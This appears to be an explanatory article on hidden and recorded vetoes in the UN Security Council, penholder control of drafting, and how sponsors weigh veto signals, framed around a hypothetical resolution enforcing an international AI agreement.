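# Hidden vetoes in the UN Security Council and the enforcement of AI agreements

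## What is a hidden veto, and how does it differ from a recorded one?

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security, and it can make decisions that bind all 193 UN member states. Five of its fifteen members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold permanent seats (the P5). The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten (the E10) for two-year terms. Any permanent member can veto a substantive decision by voting against a draft that otherwise has enough support. The Council records each veto cast in a meeting. But a permanent member can often get the same result earlier, without voting, because the states that write a draft tend to drop or soften it when they expect a veto. Diplomats call this a hidden veto, or pocket veto, and the official count does not include it.

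The rule behind both kinds of veto dates from February 1945, when the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on it at the Yalta conference. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council's work, recounts the reasoning. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the council could block action, and gridlock followed. The great powers wanted to keep that right for themselves alone, arguing that they could not take on a duty to act for peace through decisions they had opposed. Smaller states objected unsuccessfully at the San Francisco conference. Changing the rule now would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

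### How the Council votes

Article 27 of the UN Charter separates procedural decisions from all others. A procedural decision, such as adopting a meeting's agenda, needs nine votes from any of the fifteen members. Any other decision counts as substantive and needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" under Article 27(3).

Two votes in September 2026 show the difference. Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* reported that China and Russia opposed holding a briefing on the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran, but the Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. About a week later, the United States proposed a draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor those sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reported that the draft failed despite receiving eleven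 votes in favor, with two against and two abstentions.

Read literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote yes. The Council has never read the phrase that way when a member chooses to abstain, and the International Court of Justice endorsed this practice in 1971. In resolution 284 of 1970, the Council had asked the Court about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court disagreed because the Council had consistently allowed resolutions to pass despite voluntary abstentions by permanent members, and UN members had generally accepted this. A permanent member can therefore show its displeasure without blocking a resolution, and sponsors who can't get its yes vote can still bargain for its abstention.

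A permanent member's no vote is a formal veto only if the draft had the nine votes it needed. News reports often get this wrong. On 30 October 2026 the Council voted on two rival drafts about Western Sahara. Russia vetoed the American draft, which had eleven votes in favour. The Russian draft then got three votes in favour, with eleven abstentions and only the United States against. allAfrica's *Western Sahara* reported two vetoes, one by each country. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, which carried the Associated Press account, correctly reported that the United States did not need its veto because the draft fell six votes short. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* also mistook a no vote for a veto, though only four members supported that draft.

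Article 27(3) also requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement. Compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and a legal scholar's count of sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990.

The duty to abstain does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which contains the Council's coercive powers. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise military force under Article 42, and member states must carry out its decisions. A permanent member accused of the breach can therefore veto measures against itself. The Council rarely used these powers during the Cold War, when it set up only two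 sanctions regimes, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

### From first text to vote

One or more Council members draft a resolution, usually led by the penholder, the member that by informal practice drafts on that subject. According to UN News' *Journey of a Security Council resolution*, specialists at the sponsor's mission in New York consult the country concerned, regional groups and other delegations, then circulate a "zero draft", a rough version meant to attract comments. Comments come back by email, in person or over WhatsApp, and some originate in national capitals. A single word can delay agreement. In December 2023, some delegations' support for a United Arab Emirates draft on Gaza depended on whether it contained the word "ceasefire".

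Most of this bargaining takes place away from UN premises. Members can also discuss a draft in closed consultations, private meetings of the full Council for which the UN publishes no official record. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) counted 47 of these consultations in the first half of 2026, compared with 104 formal meetings.

Once the penholder thinks agreement is near, it can place the draft under a silence procedure, in which the text counts as agreed unless a member objects by the penholder's deadline. An objection, which diplomats call "breaking silence", sends the draft back to negotiation.

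The finished text receives a document number and is then said to be "in blue". A vote normally follows within 24 hours. The members vote in public by show of hands, and the president reads out the result. A permanent member can object at any of these stages, but only the show of hands regularly leaves an official record of its opposition.

Resolutions are not the Council's only product, and each type needs a different level of agreement:

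| Product | Agreement needed | Number, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine votes and, if substantive, no permanent member against | 14 |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | 2 |
| Press statement | All fifteen members; not a formal outcome | 16 |

A presidential statement is a formal text that the president issues in the Council's name. Any member, permanent or elected, can block one, so a failed statement is poor evidence of a hidden veto. At least five draft statements failed in the first seven months of 2026, on subjects from Somalia to the rule of law, some after weeks of talks. Sponsors also can't easily use a statement to get around a permanent member that opposes their resolution, because the statement needs that member's consent too.

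### What makes a veto hidden

Security Council Report defines a hidden veto as a draft that sponsors never formally present for a vote, or present only after significant changes, because one or more permanent members explicitly or implicitly threaten to veto it. In an explicit veto threat, the member says it will vote against the draft. Often a delegation says only that it "cannot support" a text, which is signalled opposition, and the sponsors must infer whether it would veto. Sometimes would-be sponsors censor themselves, holding back because they remember earlier vetoes, even though nobody has said anything. Counting this self-censorship as a hidden veto stretches the definition from threatened vetoes to expected ones.

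Sponsors may drop a text as a result. In spring 2026 Bahrain and the United States drafted a resolution on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. By early May it was in blue and apparently had 138 UN members as co-sponsors. China and Russia expressed concerns about its provisions, and the Council never voted on it. Security Council Report judged a veto likely. On 7 April, the same two countries had vetoed a Bahraini draft on the safety of shipping in the strait. Neither draft became a resolution, but the official count of vetoes includes only the April one.

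In other cases the text survives but loses language that a permanent member dislikes. This dilution is harder to see because it can end in a unanimous vote. Nahory (2004), in *The Hidden Veto*, describes a French draft of January 2004 on children in armed conflict. The draft drew on a report by the UN Secretary-General that listed Northern Ireland and Chechnya among the armed conflicts to be monitored. The United Kingdom and Russia refused to support it. The UN Secretariat then issued corrections that relabelled the two conflicts as "situations of concern", and after four months of negotiation the Council adopted resolution 1539 with no votes against. Nahory wrote for Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group, and argued for abolishing the veto. Her reading of the two refusals as veto signals is an inference, though a natural one.

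The last possibility is that nobody proposes a text. Security Council Report found that in the first seven months of 2026 members did not attempt resolutions on several intractable subjects where the risk of a veto was high, and it noted that the Council had held no votes on drafts about Ukraine, the Occupied Palestinian Territory, Myanmar or Sudan. The evidence is weakest in this case because a draft can be missing for many reasons besides fear of a veto, such as a lack of nine votes or of any state willing to do the work.

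The search for the next Secretary-General has made opposition unusually visible before a vote. The Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation. Members first hold secret straw polls, in which the permanent members' ballots are a different colour. WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* reported on the tenth poll, held around the start of December 2026. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received eleven ballots encouraging her candidacy, two more than a recommendation needs. Four ballots discouraged it, including two from permanent members. No formal vote followed, and the Council does not disclose which permanent members cast those two ballots. Negotiations over a resolution have no coloured ballots to show that a permanent member is opposed.

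A formal veto also has consequences that a hidden one does not. The member that casts it normally explains its vote in the chamber, as China and Russia did in April when they argued that the Hormuz draft could legitimise the use of force without clear limits. The General Assembly then meets to debate the matter under the veto initiative, which it adopted in 2022 as resolution 76/262. A draft abandoned during negotiation triggers no such debate. Often it never becomes an official Council document either, since sponsors mostly circulate a text officially only when they reasonably expect it to pass.

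### The formal record

From 1946 to the end of 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. The first number is higher because two or three members sometimes veto the same text. Security Council Report takes these figures from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), which lists the date, subject and tally of each. Permanent members vetoed at least three more drafts in 2026. China and Russia both vetoed the drafts on the Strait of Hormuz in April and the Iran sanctions experts in September, and Russia alone vetoed the draft on Western Sahara in October. That makes at least 325 vetoes on 267 texts by the end of October 2026.

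| Permanent member | Through 2025 | January–October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (including the Soviet Union) | 155 | 3 | 158 |
| United States | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Not officially attributed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 320 | 5 | 325 |

The two unattributed vetoes were cast in private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged them. China's total includes one veto from 1955, when the Republic of China held the seat. Other lists differ slightly. For example, the *Security Council* veto list from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library omits three amendments vetoed in 2023 and 2025. Some older entries show vetoes on drafts that had only seven or eight votes, because the Council had eleven members until the mid-1960s and seven votes were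 enough to pass a draft.

The totals in the table count how often a member openly defeated a text that had enough votes, so they are a poor guide to how often it got its way. France and the United Kingdom last cast a veto on 23 December 1989, jointly with the United States, on a draft about Panama, but they may have used the power since. If Nahory's account of resolution 1539 is right, the United Kingdom got the wording it wanted in 2004 with no negative vote.

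### What an AI enforcement resolution would be

An AI enforcement resolution is a hypothetical Council resolution responding to a state's breach of an international agreement on artificial intelligence. It might demand that the state halt a prohibited activity, require it to admit inspectors, or impose sanctions until it complied. To make these terms binding, sponsors would probably invoke Chapter VII, and they would need nine votes with no permanent member voting against. SCProcedure's list contains no vetoed text on AI, and none of the three drafts vetoed between January and October 2026 concerned AI. But these records would not include a draft that its sponsors showed to only a few delegations and then dropped.

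## Who writes the draft, and what can the drafter prevent?

The member that writes a draft largely decides whether it reaches more than a few delegations. On most subjects that member, called the penholder, is France, the United Kingdom or the United States (the P3). All three can veto, but a penholder that doesn't want a resolution on its subject rarely needs to, because it can choose not to write one.

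### How the system arose

In the early 1990s the Council's president chaired most negotiations on resolutions, and all fifteen members took part. By 2004 sponsors ran the negotiations themselves and conferred mainly with the states that could veto their drafts, an ambassador told a workshop for new members. The ambassador had served on the Council in 1993–94 and had returned for a second term.

Security Council Report's *The Penholder System* (2018) identifies the 2006 talks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea as the most prominent early model. One of the P3 wrote the text and agreed it with the other two, and the three then negotiated it with China and Russia. The elected members received the result shortly before the vote, with a warning that amendments might upset the deal. They mostly accepted this because nuclear proliferation involved the permanent members' interests,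 although South Africa delayed a resolution on Iran for several days in 2008 so that its government could study it.

The P3 soon worked this way on other conflicts. They informally divided the subjects among themselves in about 2008 and 2009, and the division was firm by 2010. When Libya, Yemen, South Sudan, Mali and Colombia later became major concerns of the Council, one of the three took on the drafting each time.

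Nobody appoints a penholder, and the Charter doesn't mention the role. A member that already drafts on a subject normally continues to do so. If a subject is new or has no established penholder, as with artificial intelligence, the role goes to whichever member starts writing drafts and meets no serious resistance. Australia and Luxembourg, both elected members, became penholders on the humanitarian side of the Syrian war in 2013 by writing drafts without first asking for consent.

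Members sometimes compete to write the draft. Japan was the penholder on Afghanistan until it left the Council at the end of 2024, and China, Pakistan and South Korea all wanted to succeed it. The United States resisted China's bid. In February 2025 China and Pakistan circulated a draft on the UN mission in Afghanistan, and South Korea and the United States circulated another the next day. Members merged the two, and China eventually became sole penholder.

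### Who holds the pen now

In May 2026 the P3 held or shared the pen on 34 of the Council's 45 active agenda items, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). Gifkins (2021), in *Beyond the Veto*, put the figure for 2019 at 30 of 39. The share was nearly the same in both years, at 77 percent in 2019 and 76 percent in 2026, though the two counts may treat shared pens differently.

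The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025. The P3 drafted 28 of them alone and nine with a partner:

| Member | Subjects it drafted on alone | Resolutions | Subjects it drafted on jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lebanon | 6 | Ship inspections off Libya (with Greece) |
| United Kingdom | Colombia, Cyprus, Iraq and Kuwait, Libya, Somalia, Al-Shabaab sanctions, Yemen | 11 | None |
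| United States | South Sudan, Sudan sanctions, Abyei, Israel and Palestine, Ukraine, Western Sahara, counter-terrorism | 11 | Haiti (with Panama), the Red Sea (with Greece), the Golan Heights (with Russia) |

Two of the other seven resolutions concerned elections to the International Court of Justice and had no penholder. Of the remaining five, China and Denmark jointly drafted one on Afghanistan, and elected members drafted one on Bosnia and three on general themes.

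The table leaves out subjects on which the penholder got no resolution adopted that year. The United Kingdom, for example, also holds the pen on Sudan and Myanmar. The Council's five European members took over as penholders on Ukraine in 2026, after American policy on the war shifted in 2025.

### What the drafter controls

A proposal can fail before anyone drafts it. Other members defer to the penholder as an "unspoken default", according to Security Council Report, so the Council may act late or not at all if the penholder is unwilling to act or busy with other crises. In 2026 the United Kingdom explored a text on what should follow the UN political mission in Somalia, which is due to close on 31 October. Somalia, itself an elected member, was uncomfortable with the idea, and the United Kingdom got no further. Inaction like this is a hidden veto only if the penholder expects another permanent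 member to vote no.

Once a draft exists, the other members have to argue for anything the drafter left out. New Zealand's ambassador complained in 2016 that they had to accept a text largely as presented or risk being accused of wrecking an important document. In February 2025 the United States alone drafted resolution 2774, in which the Council called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. The draft contained no reference to Russia's full-scale invasion and no commitment to Ukraine's territorial integrity. All five European members abstained, including France and the United Kingdom, which could have vetoed it, and the resolution passed with the other ten votes.

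The order of consultation matters because the members consulted first can change or stop a text before the others see it. A penholder usually consults the other permanent members first, and on African subjects it now often includes the three African elected members. If it drops a clause then, the remaining members may not learn that the clause existed. They may also get little time to review the rest of the draft. In January 2019 the United Kingdom discussed a new UN mission for the Yemeni port of Hodeidah with the other permanent members before it sent the draft to the full Council on Friday the 11th. Security Council Report's *Yemen* (2019) records that comments were due on Monday and that members expected to vote on Wednesday.

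The penholder also decides which amendments to accept. In November 2025 the United Kingdom tried to strengthen the sanctions on Yemen. It revised its draft twice in a week and then placed it under a silence procedure, which China and Russia broke. The United Kingdom still put the text in blue without further changes (Security Council Report, 2025). The Council adopted it the next day as resolution 2801, and neither China nor Russia used its veto. A penholder can use the same discretion to defeat a proposal, either by refusing the change that would win a ninth vote or by accepting so many changes that the original supporters lose interest.

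Finally, the penholder chooses when to ask for a vote. Negotiations to renew a peacekeeping mandate or a sanctions regime typically take two or three weeks. Penholders sometimes dislike a longer timetable because it gives others time to raise contentious issues. An expiring mandate puts pressure on everyone, since a failed vote could close a mission. Members can relieve that pressure by agreeing a short extension, as they did for Afghanistan in March 2026. A proposal for something new has no expiry date, so its drafter can leave it in negotiation indefinitely.

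### The British drafts on Yemen

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia intervened in Yemen's civil war on the government's side against the Houthi rebels. The following month the Council adopted resolution 2216, which demanded that the Houthis withdraw from the areas they had seized and give up their weapons. The coalition relied on this resolution to set the terms for ending the war, and Saudi Arabia opposed replacing it. The United Kingdom, a close partner of Saudi Arabia, led the Council's drafting on Yemen.

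On 8 October 2016, coalition aircraft bombed a funeral in Sana'a and killed more than 140 people. Five days later, the United Kingdom told the Council that it would draft a resolution calling for a halt to the fighting. On 16 October it met Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States in London, then announced that it would wait. It still hadn't proposed a draft when Security Council Report's *Yemen* (2016) reviewed the situation for December. One reason was that the peace plan kept changing and the United Kingdom wanted its text to fit the plan. Some also speculated that it was using the prospect of a resolution as leverage over Saudi Arabia.

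The same thing nearly happened again two years later. In October 2018 the UN's humanitarian chief, Mark Lowcock, warned that famine threatened as many as 14 million Yemenis. He asked the Council to support five measures, including a ceasefire around ports and other essential infrastructure. The United Kingdom told members at the start of November it was preparing a resolution. By mid-November it had discussed the text with the other permanent members and consulted coalition countries, but most elected members had not seen it, according to Security Council Report's *Yemen Briefing and Consultations* (2018). The United Kingdom apparently wanted the coalition's backing so that the coalition would comply.

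The full Council received the draft on 19 November. Arab News' *UN draft resolution calls for Yemen truce* (2018) reported that the draft called for an immediate truce in Hodeidah and set a two-week deadline for removing all barriers to aid. Negotiations then went on hold. Some Council members worried about the timing because peace talks were about to open in Sweden. Saudi Arabia threatened that the coalition and the Yemeni government would stop working with the UN envoy if the Council adopted the text. Middle East Eye's *UAE, Saudis 'blackmailed' states into blocking UN resolution on Yemen* relayed a similar account from diplomats who had spoken to The Guardian.

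The talks took place from 6 to 13 December and produced a ceasefire agreement for Hodeidah. On 17 December the United Kingdom circulated a new draft that endorsed the agreement and kept some of Lowcock's requests. Security Council Report's *Security Council to Vote on Yemen Resolution* (2018) describes what followed:

- The United States and Kuwait opposed including humanitarian issues, and the United States wanted a paragraph on arms embargo violations to name Iran.
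- The United Kingdom cut back the humanitarian language and added Iran, then deleted Iran because Russia would not accept it.
- Kuwait and the United States broke silence on the next version. The United States then proposed its own draft, with no humanitarian provisions.
- The United Kingdom put its text in blue on 20 December, but kept negotiating with the United States alone. The version put in blue the next morning had lost a paragraph on investigating alleged violations of the laws of war and holding those responsible to account.

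The United States also made concessions, accepting provisions on aid access and on reopening Sana'a airport and dropping language that condemned Houthi missile attacks. The Council adopted the compromise on 21 December as resolution 2451, which authorised a first team of ceasefire monitors for 30 days. The United Kingdom had reason to settle quickly. The Guardian's *Saudi and US resistance delays UN resolution on Yemen ceasefire* (2018) reported that the UN general leading the monitors might arrive in Hodeidah without a mandate if the resolution was not agreed soon.

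The November delay is good evidence that the penholder controls timing, but weak evidence of a hidden veto. The clearest objection came from Saudi Arabia, which had no seat on the Council, and there is no firm record of a permanent member threatening to vote no that month. The delay may have been sensible, since a resolution that drove the coalition away from the talks could have prevented the ceasefire. December is a stronger case of dilution. The Guardian's *UN agrees Yemen ceasefire resolution after fraught talks and US veto threat* (2018) reported a veto threat, and the text lost provisions the United States had opposed.

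### Influence beyond the veto

The Charter gives permanent members only two advantages over elected ones, a veto and a seat that doesn't expire. Gifkins, of the University of Manchester, asked how permanent members dominate negotiations far more than these advantages would suggest. Most earlier studies followed a single conflict or one state's foreign policy, but she compared the roles of permanent members, elected members and the UN Secretariat across many subjects, using recent examples and existing research. She uses the term "institutional power" to explain that the Council's formal structure shapes the relationships between its members, so that permanent members gain influence no rule gives them.

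Gifkins finds this influence in hidden vetoes (which she calls informal vetoes), control over the agenda and penholding. When the Council referred the situation in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, the United States used a veto threat to exempt nationals of most states that had not joined the court from prosecution. In 2019 it used another to remove provisions on sexual and reproductive health care for survivors of sexual violence. Both resolutions passed. Gifkins believes that threats rarely block a resolution completely. Her main example of a complete block is the failed American and British attempt to get authorisation for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But complete blocks may look rare partly because abandoned drafts often leave no public trace.

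Council members can add an item to the agenda without facing a veto, but they only occasionally do so against a permanent member's wishes. No rule reserves drafting for the P3. China and Russia could have drafted more resolutions, but in 2019 China was not the penholder on any issue, and Russia was a penholder only for Central Asia and, jointly, for the Golan Heights. Gifkins concludes that members accept the P3's role, sometimes unwillingly, as the way the Council works. Her examples show that these forms of influence exist, but not how often a penholder has prevented a resolution.

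Elected members have more influence than the voting rules alone give them. In statistical models of those rules, each elected member has almost no power over the result, because a drafter can usually find nine votes without that member. But Gifkins argues that drafters value unanimity because it makes a resolution look more legitimate and easier to implement. Between 2000 and 2020, 87 percent of the 1,328 resolutions voted on had the support of all fifteen members. An elected member can therefore ask for changes in return for its vote, as Qatar and Indonesia did in 2007 over resolution 1769 on peacekeeping in Darfur.

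Support from the region concerned brings even more influence. During the 2011 talks on Libya, Lebanon linked the Council to the Arab League and secured a ban on foreign occupation in resolution 1973. Elected members also gain influence by working as a group or through skilled diplomats. Australia, for example, overcame Russian resistance to obtain a resolution calling for an investigation into the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

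This bargaining power may be shrinking. Security Council Report found that 61.4 percent of the resolutions adopted in 2025 were unanimous, the lowest share since the Cold War. A drafter that no longer expects fifteen votes has less reason to make concessions to win the last few.

The Secretariat has no vote, but it supplies much of the information members rely on. UN peacekeeping planners often set out the options for a mission and suggest wording for its mandate, and the Council usually follows their advice closely. Secretaries-General can also change how members think about a problem, as Kofi Annan did by promoting the idea of a responsibility to protect civilians from atrocities. The Secretariat has the least influence where a major power has a strategic interest. Penholders sometimes disregard its analysis for national or political reasons.

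### The case for and against the system

The P3 defend their role mainly by citing their experience and capacity. Their diplomats know the history of each subject and the wording of past resolutions, while an elected member leaves after two years, often taking its expertise with it. Having a standing penholder also makes someone responsible for acting when a crisis breaks out or a mandate is about to expire. In a 2017 note on working methods, all fifteen members agreed that the system was meant to allow timely action and preserve continuity. The P3 add that negotiations fail because the major powers disagree, regardless of who drafts the text. Security Council Report partly supports them, attributing the recent drop in unanimity more to clashes of policy and interest than to poor negotiating methods.

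Elected members object that they make up two-thirds of the Council but often see a text too late to change it. Angola's ambassador, speaking for six elected members in 2015, argued that the penholder system increased the risk of texts that served only the permanent members' interests. Elected members chair most sanctions committees, yet in 2018 penholders rarely showed these chairs early drafts, even of resolutions on the sanctions those chairs oversaw. That November the ten elected members and the five about to join asked for a fairer division of the Council's work. Security Council Report found that penholders can run short of new ideas after years of renewing the same mandates.

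Expertise and continuity are good reasons to have an experienced drafter, but not reasons for that drafter to show a text to elected members last, or for the same three states to choose their own partners. Some governments of countries on the Council's agenda have also lost confidence in their penholder. Mali formally rejected France as its penholder in March 2023.

China and Russia support the elected members' complaints and accuse the P3 of setting artificial deadlines. It isn't clear that they would share the drafting more than the P3 do if they held more pens. China initially invited Pakistan and South Korea to draft with it on Afghanistan, but ended up holding the pen alone.

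### Shared pens and the 2024 note

Co-penholding, in which two or more members draft together, is the main change so far. P3 and elected members had shared drafting on general themes for some years before Germany joined the United Kingdom in drafting on Libya sanctions and Darfur in 2019. When another elected member asked about sharing the Libya drafting in 2021, it learned that Germany had been an exception. The practice spread after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the United States drafted with Albania on the politics of the war and France drafted with Mexico on its humanitarian effects.

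A partner can get results that a P3 member can't get alone. Mozambique shared the pen on Central Africa with the United Kingdom in 2024 and reportedly helped win Russia's agreement to a presidential statement, the first on that subject since 2019. But the P3 decide when to share the pen and with whom, and they tend to choose members that already agree with them. Some partners have little say in practice. Several of these arrangements have lapsed, including those on Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

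The written rules changed more slowly. Members first mentioned penholders in an agreed note in 2014, when they accepted that any Council member could be one, and practice stayed the same. In December 2023, after months of negotiation over rival drafts from the elected members and France, they agreed a fuller note on how penholders should behave. They incorporated its substance into Note 507, the compendium of the Council's working methods, on 13 December 2024. It now has a separate section on penholders and encourages them to:

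- share drafts as early as possible and allow reasonable time to consider them;
- discuss each draft resolution with all members at least once, unless it is a technical extension;
- consult the chairs of relevant sanctions committees before circulating an early draft;
- consult the states concerned and consider members with regional expertise as co-penholders.

Note 507 contains no penalty for ignoring these guidelines and no procedure for replacing a penholder that declines to act. Members have suggested a code of conduct but have done little to write one.

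Any member can still table its own draft, with or without the penholder's consent. Russia often does so to compete with texts from the P3 (France, the United Kingdom and the United States), sometimes putting a draft straight into blue, the final form for a vote, without negotiation. Most of these drafts fail for lack of votes. The ten elected members have had more success with joint drafts. In March 2024 they drafted resolution 2728, the Council's first call for a ceasefire in the Gaza war. They wrote three more drafts on Gaza over the next eighteen months, but the United States vetoed all three, though the other fourteen members voted for each.

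## How does private opposition stop or weaken a draft?

A sponsor that wants its draft adopted has to find out beforehand how each permanent member would vote. Permanent members seldom announce this, but they hint at it during the negotiation, and the sponsor uses those hints to decide whether to press on, weaken the text or give up.

### The signals

The table runs from the weakest signal to the strongest.

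| Signal | Where the member gives it | What the sponsor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No comment, or "instructions pending" | Emails and meetings of specialists | Very little |
| "We cannot support this" | Meetings of specialists, private talks, closed consultations | The member won't vote yes, but might abstain |
| Breaking silence | A message to the penholder before its deadline | The member wants the text changed or stopped |
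| A request not to proceed | Talks between ambassadors or ministers | New wording probably won't be enough |
| An explicit threat | Usually private talks, occasionally the press | The member will vote no unless the text changes |

A delegation that says it is waiting for instructions may be telling the truth, since a foreign ministry can take days to read a draft, or it may be stalling. "Cannot support" is also ambiguous, because the member may still abstain and let the resolution pass.

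An objection under the silence procedure is firmer because the member has to make it by a deadline, but it still doesn't commit the member to voting no. China and Russia broke silence on the British draft on Yemen sanctions in November 2025 and then let it pass. They broke silence twice on Bahrain's draft on the Strait of Hormuz in spring 2026 and then vetoed it.

A member's requests can be more informative than how often it objects. A member that proposes new wording usually has a version it could accept. In the Hormuz talks, France offered wording, while China and Russia urged Bahrain not to go ahead at all. Russia later told the General Assembly that it had kept making this request "up to the very last moment", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the veto debate.

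Permanent members mostly keep explicit threats private. Nahory argues that this lets them shift other members' positions while appearing well-intentioned to the public. She treats France's threat in early 2003 to block a resolution authorising war against Iraq as a rare exception. France made the threat openly, confident that worldwide support would help other Council members resist American pressure.

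### Why sponsors believe a signal, or don't

A private threat is easy to make, and a member can abandon it without embarrassment. A permanent member that intends to abstain therefore has a reason to hint at a veto, because the hint may get the draft weakened. A public threat is harder to take back, so sponsors have more reason to believe it.

Sponsors also compare the signal with the member's interests and past votes. In the Hormuz case, these suggested different outcomes. *Bahrain pushes UN-backed action for Hormuz shipping; France tables rival text* (Irish, 2026) reported that, two days after Bahrain circulated its first draft, diplomats told Reuters it was unlikely to get through the Council. China and Russia, which both had vetoes, were Iran's partners. But Russia had abstained on resolution 2817, an earlier text about the same war, even though it thought that text ignored the causes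 of the conflict. It told the General Assembly that it had abstained out of understanding for the Gulf states' concerns, so they could reasonably hope it would abstain again.

Between 1946 and 2004, a sponsor couldn't dismiss a veto threat just because only one permanent member made it, since most vetoes came from one member acting alone. Permanent members defeated a little over 200 drafts in those years, and two or more of them voted no on only 27, according to figures that Wouters and Ruys (2005) cite in *Security Council Reform*.

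Sponsors also have trouble learning from experience. When they drop or weaken a draft, they never find out whether the member would have carried out its threat. When they call a vote, the member may not give its real reasons. Wouters and Ruys make this second point about formal vetoes, where there is at least a public speech to examine.

### The sponsor's choice

An invented example shows how a sponsor might weigh these signals. Suppose a Council member drafts a resolution that orders an arms embargo, and also a weaker version that only urges states to stop selling weapons. Passing the strong text would be worth 10 to the sponsor, in arbitrary units. Passing the weak text would be worth 4, and it is certain to pass. Let *p* be the chance that a permanent member vetoes the strong text, and assume that the strong text otherwise has enough votes.

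If the sponsor calls a vote on the strong text, the permanent member vetoes it with probability *p*. Otherwise, the sponsor gets 10. A veto hurts some sponsors, for example by damaging their relations with the permanent member or making them look ineffective. Suppose it is worth −2 to them. Other sponsors gain from exposing the member that blocked them, so suppose a veto is worth 2 to them.

| | Sponsor that loses 2 from a veto | Sponsor that gains 2 from a veto |
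|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a vote on the strong text | 10(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 10 − 12*p* | 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p* |
| Calls the vote if this exceeds 4, so when | *p* is below 0.5 | *p* is below 0.75 |
| Value of the vote at *p* = 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Choice at *p* = 0.6 | Weakens the text | Calls the vote |

At *p* = 0.6, both sponsors face the same permanent member with the same intentions. The first drops the embargo and the weak text passes, so the official count of vetoes doesn't change. The second has a 60 percent chance of adding a veto to that count.

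The permanent member can get its way without making a veto seem certain. Suppose the first sponsor puts the risk of a veto at 0.3. A vote is then worth 6.4 to it, well above the 4 it would get from the weak text. If a "cannot support" raises its estimate to 0.6, the sponsor will weaken the draft, even if the permanent member was bluffing and would have abstained.

An attractive compromise can have the same effect as a stronger threat. If the permanent member accepts a better version of the weak text, worth 6 to the sponsor instead of 4, the first sponsor will call a vote on the strong text only when *p* is below one third. In general, a sponsor calls the vote when

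*p* < (*S* − *D*) / (*S* − *V*),

where *S* is the value of the strong text, *D* the value of the diluted one and *V* the value of being vetoed. The formula holds as long as *V* is less than *S*.

The assumption that the weak text is sure to pass matters a lot. Let *q* be the chance that a permanent member vetoes the weak text as well. For the first sponsor, that text is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 4 − 6*q*. With *p* still at 0.6, weakening the draft beats a vote on the strong text only if *q* is below 0.2. If the permanent member objects to any resolution on the subject, changing the words won't lower the risk of a veto much, and the sponsor may do best to drop the draft or put the strong text to a vote.

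### Published models of Council bargaining

The example assumes a given chance of a veto. Researchers use formal bargaining models to try to explain what members with a veto demand and what others concede to them.

In *Voting and Vetoing*, Winter (1996) modelled a committee that divides a benefit among its members, some of whom have a veto. When members lose little by waiting, those with a veto end up with nearly all of the benefit. This is because a proposer can replace an ordinary member that asks for too much with another, but needs the consent of every veto-holder, and a veto-holder can wait for a better offer. Winter also studied deadlines as a way to reduce this advantage. A deadline should help least when a veto-holder is content for nothing to happen, as is often the case when the Council considers new measures against one of that veto-holder's partners.

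*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) adds the possibility that a powerful state acts without the Council. If its threat to do so is credible, a veto won't stop the action, and the other permanent members may accept a text they dislike to have some say over what happens. This could make a veto less likely when the sponsor has a strong military ally.

The Hormuz vote fits Voeten's argument poorly. China and Russia vetoed the draft even though the United States, which backed it, was already fighting Iran. According to Hindustan Times' *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, the American ambassador said after the vote that the result did not restrict American action in self-defence. China told the General Assembly that the Council must not give unauthorised military operations "a veneer of legitimacy". The Council's approval therefore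 mattered to China whether or not the fighting went on.

Both models explain why a veto-holder's objection is worth more than another member's, but neither deals directly with the choice between a quiet retreat and a public defeat. The example shows that sponsors facing the same objection can respond differently, depending on what they would gain or lose from a recorded veto.

### Resolution 1539

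France's 2004 draft on children in armed conflict was weakened before it became Resolution 1539, and no member voted against it. The Secretary-General's report behind the draft, dated 10 November 2003, listed fifteen countries and territories, according to Nahory. The list included Northern Ireland and Chechnya, so monitoring would have meant UN scrutiny of British and Russian territory.

The two countries' refusal to support the text is only the second signal in the table above, but it was enough to get the "armed conflict" label removed from both places.

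The change was unusually well hidden because the Secretariat made it in two corrections to the report, not in the draft resolution, so someone comparing successive drafts could miss the concession. The corrections have UN document numbers, but they don't show that anyone threatened a veto to get the wording changed.

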